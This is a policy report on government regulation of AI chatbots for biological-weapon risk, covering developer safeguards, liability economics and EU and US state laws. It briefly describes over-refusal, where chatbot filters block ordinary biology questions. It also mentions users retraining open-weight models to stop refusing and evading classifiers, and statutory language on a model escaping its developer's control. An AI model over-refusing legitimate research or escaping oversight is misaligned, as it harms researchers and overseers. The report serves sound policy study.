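# Government regulation of AI chatbots for biological risk and the incentives it creates for developers

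## How chatbots could help a biological attacker, and what developers control

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it, including scientific papers. The company that trains the model, called its developer, usually also offers the chatbot to the public, and so decides how it responds to questions about dangerous biology. Lawmakers and journalists are increasingly interested in that decision because an answer that helps a student or a vaccine researcher might also help someone make a biological weapon, which is a disease-causing microbe or a toxin spread on purpose.

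Laws and company documents usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, under the abbreviation CBRN. Chatbot developers worry most about the biological kind. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives two reasons in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus, unlike a chemical or a bomb, can spread far beyond the people an attacker first meant to harm. Laboratory supplies and made-to-order DNA have also become cheaper and easier to get, which has weakened obstacles that once protected the public without anyone having to maintain them. Natural pandemics indicate the possible scale. Steph Guerra (2026), who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million and deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million. Anthropic describes the danger as low in probability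 and high in impact, and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and failure at any one of them can end the attempt. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein-design model, lists seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Four broad stages are enough to show where a chatbot could help: planning, acquiring, producing and delivering.

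A chatbot can help an attacker most with planning, which is mostly reading and judgement. Much of the relevant science is already public, but it is scattered among sources that contradict one another, and a beginner cannot easily tell which are right. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions about this material, unlike a web page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on advanced AI, concludes that novices can find such information and put it in context faster with chatbots than with internet searches.

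At the acquisition stage, the attacker needs equipment and biological material. A chatbot's advice may still be of some use, but the obstacles are now partly physical and partly legal, because a chatbot cannot supply a sample, suppliers control some materials, and many check who is ordering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) identifies DNA manufacture as the natural place for a check that does not depend on the chatbot, since that is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

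Producing the agent is laboratory work, and experts disagree most about this stage. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge that people learn at the bench and rarely write down, such as what a reaction looks like when it is going wrong or which step in a printed procedure everybody changes. A chatbot can suggest why an experiment failed, and some now respond to pictures and speech while the user works. It is unclear whether this makes up for missing experience. Chan and colleagues interpret the controlled studies so far as showing that chatbots clearly help with tasks done on a computer and help much less with tasks done by hand.

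Delivering the agent is also difficult, and even governments have found biological weapons awkward to use. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described them as unwieldy and imprecise, which it thought made large attacks by states unlikely in the near term. It also noted that lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex. The basic worry about chatbots is that this complexity, which has protected the public fairly well, will become less of an obstacle.

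### Uplift, and who gets it

The technical term for a chatbot's contribution is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet and books alone. Reciting a textbook passage provides no uplift, however alarming the passage looks, because the reader could have opened the textbook. But a chatbot may provide a good deal of uplift by spotting the mistake in a beginner's plan, even if every fact in its answer is public.

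Uplift also depends on who is using the chatbot. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor gains information and help with problems but still lacks skill and equipment, while an organised group can combine its members' abilities to put the same information into practice. A state programme already has experts, so it gains proportionally less, though even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. People with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A laboratory insider is a separate problem because they may already have the materials and authorisation that outsiders lack.

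Sources disagree about how much chatbots can already help an attacker. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. A month later, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", although capabilities were advancing very fast. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a person can get guidance on every step and still fail to carry it out. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI system pursuing a biological weapon by itself, and argues that the nearer danger is AI making the work easier for people who already mean harm.

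Biological design tools, another type of AI, could also help an attacker. They learn from biological data instead of ordinary text and can propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Harvard's Belfer Center regards lower barriers to information as the most immediate risk and the design of pathogens with AI as the gravest in the long run. The distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear because chatbots can increasingly operate the tools for users, including people who couldn't run the specialist software themselves but can ask for its output in plain English.

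### Dual-use knowledge

Developers cannot always block dangerous questions without also blocking legitimate ones, because the two often look the same. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a chatbot why a certain respiratory virus spreads more easily indoors in winter, because she wants to know when to run a trial and whom to vaccinate first. An attacker who wants to know how an outbreak would grow might type the same sentence. The correct answer is the same for both, and it is taught in any public health course. Knowledge and tools that serve both legitimate research and weapons are called dual-use, and much of biology is dual-use.

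The developer can see the question, the account that sent it and perhaps the earlier conversation, but not the purpose behind it. It can refuse and fail the researcher, or answer and accept that it may be helping an attacker. Nearly everybody would say it should answer a question as elementary as this one, because an attacker would gain almost nothing. The choice becomes harder as questions grow more specialised, because the answers could help an attacker more and are also more valuable to the few scientists who need them. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, released in 2026 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions; an update in August cut the mistaken blocks by about 85 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

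Refusing a legitimate question because it resembles a dangerous one is called over-refusal. It harms people too, because patients wait longer for a treatment, but these victims are harder to identify.

### What a developer controls

A developer can intervene at several points in a model's life, starting with the training data, from which it can leave out material on dangerous pathogens. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training. Excluding data is harder for a chatbot, because it also learns ordinary medicine from papers that would help an attacker.

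The developer then trains the model to decline certain requests. The developer can also run a classifier, a separate model that reads the user's question, the chatbot's answer or both, and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. Anthropic runs such classifiers in real time on its more capable models and deliberately aims them at a narrow class of information. Because the classifier is separate from the chatbot, the company can adjust it without retraining the chatbot.

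Developers also monitor users' activity for patterns that no single question would reveal, and they ban accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven categories of activity, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological part describes five cases of researchers doing advanced work with possible weapons applications, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts. It did not name the people, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic said the researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, which is suspicious but doesn't establish what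 that purpose was. So even a developer that has the full conversations and time to investigate may be unable to tell whether the work it stopped was meant for a weapon.

Under vetted access, the developer checks a user's identity and reasons, then relaxes the restrictions for that user, so that a vaccine researcher can get answers that an anonymous user cannot. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering versions of this to life scientists and people working on biodefence.

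The last choice is whether to release the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If the developer keeps them, every user has to go through its service, with its filters and monitoring. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it privately. Open-weight models are very useful to researchers, who can study and adapt them freely. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. Chan and colleagues rank control over access as the most important safeguard because the others depend on the developer still running the system.

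Most leading developers explain how they will make these choices in a safety framework, a published plan that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic reviewed the frameworks that leading developers had published by July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biological risk.

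The frameworks led developers to strengthen their safeguards that year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI switched on its stronger safeguards for the first time with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind added protections after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they lacked definitive evidence of danger and were acting as a precaution. Precaution is a defensible response to the risk of a rare catastrophe, but the companies decide for themselves when it is warranted. A company under more commercial pressure might decide that the same ambiguous results don't justify stronger safeguards.

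### Why governments take an interest

The problem with leaving the matter to the companies is what economists call an external cost, or negative externality. This is a cost that falls on somebody who is neither the producer nor the customer, such as the harm to neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* applies the idea to AI and weapons of mass destruction. It fits biological attacks fairly well, because the people who fell ill would mostly be strangers to the developer, many of them in countries where it does no business, and they would have had no say in how its chatbot answers questions.

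Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and reduces the expected harm from attacks (the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage) by $100 million a year. Society is $90 million a year better off with it. But if the developer would bear only 4 percent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard saves it only $4 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. In general, a safeguard that costs *C* and reduces expected harm by *H* is worth having whenever *H* exceeds *C*, but it saves the developer money only when *sH* exceeds *C*, where *s* is the share of the harm that the developer would bear. When *s* is small, a company that considers only its own finances will leave out safeguards that everyone else would want. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause.

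Nobody knows the real values of *H* or *s*, and developers do adopt costly safeguards that no court has ordered. Biological research also benefits people who may never have paid for a chatbot, such as patients cured by a new drug. A rule that charged developers for attacks but gave them no credit for cures would push them to refuse too many requests.

Another reason for governments to be involved is that neither they nor the companies can see the whole threat. Companies have records of what suspicious users typed, while governments have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. According to an article in Time, this division has led to "a dangerous silence". Britain has tried to address it with money as well as rules. In the autumn of 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, to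 speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

### From a rule to an attacker

A law on chatbots can affect an attacker only indirectly. Legal or public pressure changes what the developer chooses to do, the developer's choice changes the chatbot's answers, and the change in answers may change what an attacker is able to do. Suppose a legislature threatens to fine developers that have no safeguards against biological misuse. A company responds by adding a classifier, the chatbot stops answering a certain class of question, and a person who was depending on those answers gets stuck.

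A law can fail to reduce the risk at each step between the legislature and the attacker. The company might respond to the law by writing a longer document without changing its product. A new classifier might block a vaccine researcher's question but miss an attacker's because it is phrased more innocently. Or the chatbot's answers might change as the legislature hoped but make no difference, because the attacker switches to an open-weight model or could never have managed the laboratory work.

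There is also less evidence about how much a chatbot's answers would help a real attacker than about the laws or the answers themselves. Anyone can read a statute, and outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but an experiment that faithfully measured their value to an attacker could itself be dangerous or illegal. Researchers therefore mostly give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they disagree about how close the resemblance is.

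## What a developer gains and loses by restricting biology answers

A developer that restricts its chatbot's answers about biology pays for the restriction every year. It has to build and run classifiers and employ people to investigate suspicious accounts, and it loses customers when the chatbot refuses legitimate questions. In return, it becomes less likely to face damages, fines or a scandal. Whether a company that considered only its own finances would pay for safeguards depends on the size of these savings.

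### The two conditions

The table gives each quantity a symbol and an invented value, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | yearly cost of the safeguards, including customers lost to over-refusal | $100 million |
| *d* | how far the safeguards lower the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |
| *h* | harm the pandemic would do | $10 trillion |
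| *q* | chance that a court would hold the developer liable for it | 0.2 |
| *y* | the most the developer could pay | $500 billion |
| *R* | expected yearly saving from avoiding bad press | $60 million |
| *F* | expected yearly saving from avoiding fines | $45 million |

Society is better off with the safeguards when

*d* × *h* > *C*

and the developer saves money by adding them when

*d* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*) + *R* + *F* > *C*.

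The expression min(*h*, *y*) means the smaller of the two amounts, since a court cannot collect more than the company has.

For society, reducing the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 1 in 20,000 is worth $500 million a year, five times the safeguards' $100 million cost. If the pandemic happened, the developer would have a one in five chance of losing $500 billion, an expected loss of $100 billion, so the same reduction in risk saves it only $5 million a year. The safeguards also make a $150 million scandal 40 percentage points less likely, which is worth $60 million to the developer, and a $1.5 billion fine 3 percentage points less likely, which is worth $45 million. Altogether the developer saves $110 million, $10 million more than it spends.

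No single one of the three savings would pay for the safeguards. The savings from avoiding bad press and fines together come to $105 million, which is just enough, so in this example the threat of lawsuits does not affect the decision. If the safeguards lowered the chance of a fine by only 0.02, perhaps because the regulator had too few inspectors to catch companies without them, *F* would fall to $30 million and the total to $95 million. The developer would then drop the safeguards, even though they would protect the public as well as before.

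The developer can also err in the other direction, by keeping safeguards that don't work. Suppose the safeguards are useless against real attackers, so that *d* is zero. Society then loses $100 million a year on them. The developer still keeps them, because its decision depends almost entirely on how other people judge them. As long as journalists and regulators believe the safeguards work, the developer avoids $105 million in bad press and fines.

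### Why lawsuits deter so little

In the example, the developer's damages fall by only 1 percent of the harm it prevents. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why this share can be so small. He compared two ways of making companies careful. Liability makes them pay after they have caused harm, while safety regulation tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell argued that the choice depends on whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

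A person or company that cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. To that person, a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000, because either would take everything. The paper also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it should not have built. A chatbot developer likewise decides how well to protect a model and whether to release it. If it had $500 billion to lose, it would treat a $10 trillion pandemic the same as a $500 billion one.

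The legal rule makes some difference to the developer's incentive. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care removes its liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely. Suppose that the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 without the safeguards and 1 in 20,000 with them, and that a court would count the safeguards as proper care. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce the developer's expected liability by $5 million. Under negligence, they reduce it by the full $10 million, which is still only a tenth of what they cost.

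Liability's other weakness is that a company may never face a successful lawsuit for the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lists several reasons: the harm may be hard to trace to its source, appear only after many years, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Tracing is especially difficult in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that an infectious release can start in one country and harm people in several others, and that different companies may have supplied the AI model, the biological material and the laboratory. Each company could plausibly blame the others.

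In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for distinguishing inability to pay from escape from suit, which economists long treated as much the same problem. The distinction matters in the example. If courts were certain to hold the developer liable but it could still pay only $500 billion, its yearly saving would rise from $5 million to $25 million. If it could pay the full $10 trillion but still had only a one-in-five chance of being liable, the saving would rise to $100 million. It would need both changes to save the full $500 million.

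Each problem has a partial remedy. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out some companies whose activities are worthwhile. And no developer has anything close to $10 trillion. For harms that don't lead to lawsuits, Shavell (2011) recommends in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* using liability fully and adding a tax to make up the shortfall. But to set the tax, the government would have to estimate each chatbot's expected harm in advance, which it cannot do reliably.

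### When regulation does better

In Shavell's 1983 model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and each extra dollar lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), by less than the dollar before. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability alone, the company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), so it takes the care that would be right for an accident costing *q* × min(*h*, *y*). With the numbers above, the developer would take precautions suited to a $100 billion disaster when it could cause one a hundred times larger.

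Regulation avoids this problem because the company has to meet the standard whether or not anyone could sue it. But the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all. The best single standard suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then have to spend too much, and more dangerous ones may spend too little. A rule on biological safeguards could go wrong in the same way if it treated a simple customer-service chatbot like a system that can help plan experiments.

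Shavell gives an example in which accidents would cost different companies between $10,000 and $100,000. If every company has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability alone works better than regulation alone. The best policy combines liability with a fairly low standard, which requires each company to spend $70 on care. If the companies have $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the best standard rises to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company would spend more than that to avoid a lawsuit. Even in this second case, a company that could cause $100,000 of harm expects to pay 30 percent of it. The developer in the pandemic example expects to pay 1 percent, so on Shavell's reasoning, preventing a catastrophe would depend almost entirely on rules.

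Liability still has some use against smaller attacks. A developer with $500 billion could pay in full for an attack that did $10 billion of harm. If it had a one in five chance of being held liable, its expected payment would be only $2 billion, but that might still justify some precautions that a regulator hadn't thought to require.

It is harder to tell who knows more about the risk for chatbots than for most products, because developers have the conversations and governments have the threat intelligence. Shavell's extended model covers a similar case, in which the company knows one part of the potential harm and the regulator knows another. Limited assets and unlikely lawsuits already reduce the care companies take. If companies also underestimate the part of the harm they cannot see, they take even less care, which strengthens the case for a standard. If they overestimate it, liability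 alone can be enough, or can even make them too careful. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows its own part of the risk, but with chatbots neither side knows how much a given answer would help an attacker, so a standard could require expensive precautions that achieve very little.

Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to inspect companies every year. That saving makes sense for falling trees and minor collisions, but less sense for pandemics, since the first trial would come after the disaster.

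Economists also disagree about whether a company that meets a safety standard should remain liable. Shavell observed that it usually does, and he thought this sensible because the threat of lawsuits leads some companies to do more than the minimum. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage companies from doing things that benefit society more than the company, such as developing new products. It concludes that meeting a standard should reduce a company's penalties in some situations and remove liability in others. The argument has some force for biology, where a chatbot may help find a treatment whose value goes mostly to patients. But it assumes that the regulator can set a good standard, and a company that met a poor one would gain protection without making anyone safer.

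### Rewarding the refusals that people can see

Regulators, journalists and customers can only respond to what they can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the problem this creates when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Its best-known example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not measure. In the model, the burden on the worker depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when it can measure part of the work well.

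Outsiders can easily judge a chatbot developer by whether its chatbot refuses alarming questions, because anyone can type a question about a notorious disease and publish the answer. It is much harder to see whether the company investigates suspicious accounts carefully, or whether its classifier recognises a dangerous request in dull technical language. Outsiders also can't directly observe the attacks that these safeguards prevent.

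Suppose the developer could replace its full safeguards with a cheap filter that refuses any question containing alarming words. The filter costs $20 million a year, another invented figure, and prevents a tenth as much harm. If journalists and regulators cannot tell the filter from the full safeguards, the yearly sums in millions of dollars are as follows.

| | Full safeguards | Cheap filter |
|---|---|---|
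| Cost | 100 | 20 |
| Saved in lawsuits | 5 | 0.5 |
| Saved in bad press | 60 | 60 |
| Saved in fines | 45 | 45 |
| Developer's net gain | 10 | 85.5 |
| Society's net gain | 400 | 30 |

The developer would choose the filter by a wide margin. Even if the regulator wasn't fooled by the filter and gave it no credit, the developer would gain $40.5 million from using it and only $10 million from the full safeguards. The possible fine would have to rise from $1.5 billion to just over $2.5 billion before the full safeguards became the cheaper choice.

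Customers partly limit this tendency, because biologists notice when a chatbot refuses ordinary questions and can cancel their subscriptions. A developer under pressure from both sides would probably refuse questions that sound dangerous and answer those that sound routine. It would have much less reason to work on the questions in between, where wording is a poor guide to danger and outsiders have more trouble spotting mistakes.

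To get around this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can weaken the reward for the measurable task, restrict what the worker may do, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Similarly, a government might require certain precautions directly instead of rewarding a low count of dangerous answers, or have an independent body test the safeguards. The comparison with employment is loose, though, because an employer can design all of a worker's pay, while a developer answers to customers, courts, regulators and the press, and no one coordinates the rewards they offer.

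### Reasons not to test

Shavell assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. A chatbot developer learns this partly by testing its models, and it can decide how much testing to do. If a law imposes duties only on companies that have found a danger, Shavell's reasoning implies that some will prefer not to find one.

Suppose that a thorough test costs $2 million and has a one in four chance of showing that a model is dangerous. A developer that finds the danger must install the $100 million safeguards, while one that has not tested does not have to. The safeguards would save the company $65 million in lawsuits and bad press, so a bad result leaves it $35 million worse off. A one in four chance of losing $35 million is an expected loss of $8.75 million, or $10.75 million including the test. A company that considered only money would not run the test, but society would gain $98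 million on average if it did, since a bad result leads to safeguards with a net benefit of $400 million.

A legislature can reverse this incentive by requiring the test and making the expected penalty for skipping it larger than $10.75 million. A company may still run the required test half-heartedly, since an inspector can more easily confirm that a test took place than that the testers tried hard. The legislature could also require the safeguards from every developer of a sufficiently powerful model, whatever the tests show.

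The leading developers do not fit this prediction well, because they test for biological risk and some have added safeguards as a precaution. The incentive may matter more for smaller companies that journalists rarely examine, or for the last and most revealing tests at a large company.

### Competitors

The cost of safeguards to a developer depends partly on its rivals. If one chatbot refuses a biologist's question and another answers it, the first company may lose her as a customer. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $100 million a year and save it $110 million. If a rival relaxes its filters and takes away $20 million a year in business, the cost rises to $120 million, and the developer has a financial reason to relax its own filters. Even when every company is strict, each has a reason to relax first, because it can win customers whom the others refuse. A rule that binds all developers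 reduces the problem, although customers may still turn to open-weight models or companies abroad.

Competition can also improve safeguards. A company that loses customers because its chatbot refuses legitimate biology questions has a reason to build a more accurate classifier or give vetted users fuller access. Either could reduce these refusals without letting more dangerous answers through.

Developers can also try to change the rules. Without the threat of a fine, the company in the original example would drop the safeguards, saving $100 million and giving up $65 million in other benefits. Defeating the law would be worth at least $35 million a year to it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how companies and politicians use the fear of losing an international race to argue against safety rules. He replies that any advantage gained would not last, noting that the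 performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His evidence is mostly about countries, though, and a company could still profit from a few months' lead even if it made little difference to national security.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The condition for society leaves out the harm over-refusal does to patients, because *C* includes only the subscription of the biologist who leaves. In the example, the safeguards bring society a net gain of $400 million a year before counting that harm. If blocked research did more than $400 million a year of harm to patients and other outsiders, a law that forced the developer to add the safeguards would leave society worse off.

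The developer's condition counts a pandemic only as an expense to the company. Founders, directors and employees may also care a great deal about the deaths, and they and their families could be among the victims. Staff who consider a product dangerous can object or resign, which gives even an indifferent employer a reason to listen to them.

Suppose the company counts each dollar of harm to strangers as *w* dollars of its own. This adds *w* × *d* × *h* to the left side of its condition. With no fines, the developer would save $65 million and need another $35 million to justify the safeguards. Since the harm prevented is worth $500 million, *w* would only have to exceed 0.07, or 7 cents on the dollar. A small amount of concern can therefore add more to the incentive than the entire threat of lawsuits, because it applies to the whole harm and not just the part that a court could collect. The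 effect also depends on what the company believes about the risk. If its directors thought the safeguards prevented only a tenth as much harm, they would have to count each dollar of harm to strangers as about 79 cents to reach the same decision.

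## Laws that require safety plans, testing and audits

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to check their models for serious dangers, including help with biological weapons, to write a plan for dealing with those dangers, and to follow it. Lawmakers have mostly avoided telling developers which biology questions a chatbot should refuse. The laws differ most over who decides whether the plan is good enough. In Europe a regulator can overrule the developer, while in the three American states the developer mostly decides for itself.

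### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its main safety duties for chatbots on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A model counts as one if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

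Article 55 is short and does not mention biology. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Developers can meet the same duties another way, and signing and following the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will be satisfied.

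The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but has to work out for itself how to prove that it does.

Every signatory must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, whatever other risks it chooses to examine. The Code defines this as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, including by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or much more harmful. Signatories must write scenarios showing how the harm could occur. For biology, one scenario might describe a novice who uses a chatbot to make up for missing training, and another a trained scientist who uses it to save time.

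The developer then tests the model with methods at least as good as the best available. The Code's examples range from question-and-answer sets to uplift studies. The developer must also gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts. It must then use all the evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

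Next the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For CBRN risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and name the safeguards each level would require. For example, a developer might set its lower level at answering biology exam questions as well as a graduate student, and its upper level at making novices much better at harmless laboratory tasks. A model that reached only the lower level might be acceptable with a classifier. The developer has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have understated the model's abilities and users may find ways past the classifier.

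If the risk is too high, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The Code lists many possible safeguards, from filtering the training data to limiting access to vetted users, but leaves the choice to the developer. It requires only that the safeguards be appropriate and hold up against people trying to defeat them.

Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen model answers from each relevant test. It must also list the topics, including any in biology, that the developer has decided the model should refuse.

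After release, the developer must monitor the model and give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings. An exception applies to a model that scores no higher on relevant tests than one the developer already considers safe. The comparison model can be one released before the Code appeared in July 2025.

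These commitments weaken a developer's financial incentive to avoid looking for danger, because a signatory that skips the tests violates the Code whatever the results would have been. The Code does much less about over-refusal. One of its introductory recitals encourages developers to reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort. But the Code doesn't limit how many legitimate questions a chatbot may refuse, so a developer could satisfy the AI Office with a crude filter that blocks much of what biologists legitimately ask.

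Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or take it off the market.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws are similar. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, then rewrote it to resemble California's law; the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

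All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. This is ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in full in *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in the public database AGORA. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful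 human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A poisoning that could harm only a dozen people would fall outside the definition, even if a chatbot had guided the poisoner throughout.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside experts and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

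New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. But the version that New York's legislature first passed was considerably stricter. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to specify their protections and detail their testing procedures in a safety protocol, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended act requires a description of the developer's own approach and does not ban unreasonably risky releases.

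Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the main duties. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's bill originally had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. California lets safety employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, but it gives the public no such right. People injured in an attack could still try to sue under ordinary law, which all three acts leave in place.

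A smaller company with a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue and a very powerful model could ignore these duties without facing those penalties. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous, and it told a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

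### Textbook biology

In all three states, a model's answers do not count towards catastrophic risk if people could find the information "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model, the laws' term for a large general-purpose AI model. A chatbot's textbook-style explanation of how vaccines work or why some viruses spread through the air therefore does not count, even if the person asking is planning an attack.

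This fits the idea of uplift, and it means the state laws give developers no reason to refuse elementary questions. Developers may still refuse them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and the laws don't discourage that.

The exclusion is harder to apply when no single source contains the answer. Suppose a beginner describes a failed experiment, and the chatbot draws on ten published papers to work out what went wrong. The developer could argue that every fact in the answer was already public. The attorney general could reply that the diagnosis was not public, and that the beginner could never have put it together. The statutes do not define "substantially similar", but the attorney general seems to have the better argument. Much of an expert's value lies in selecting and applying public knowledge, so the developer's reading would leave very little for "expert-level assistance" to cover.

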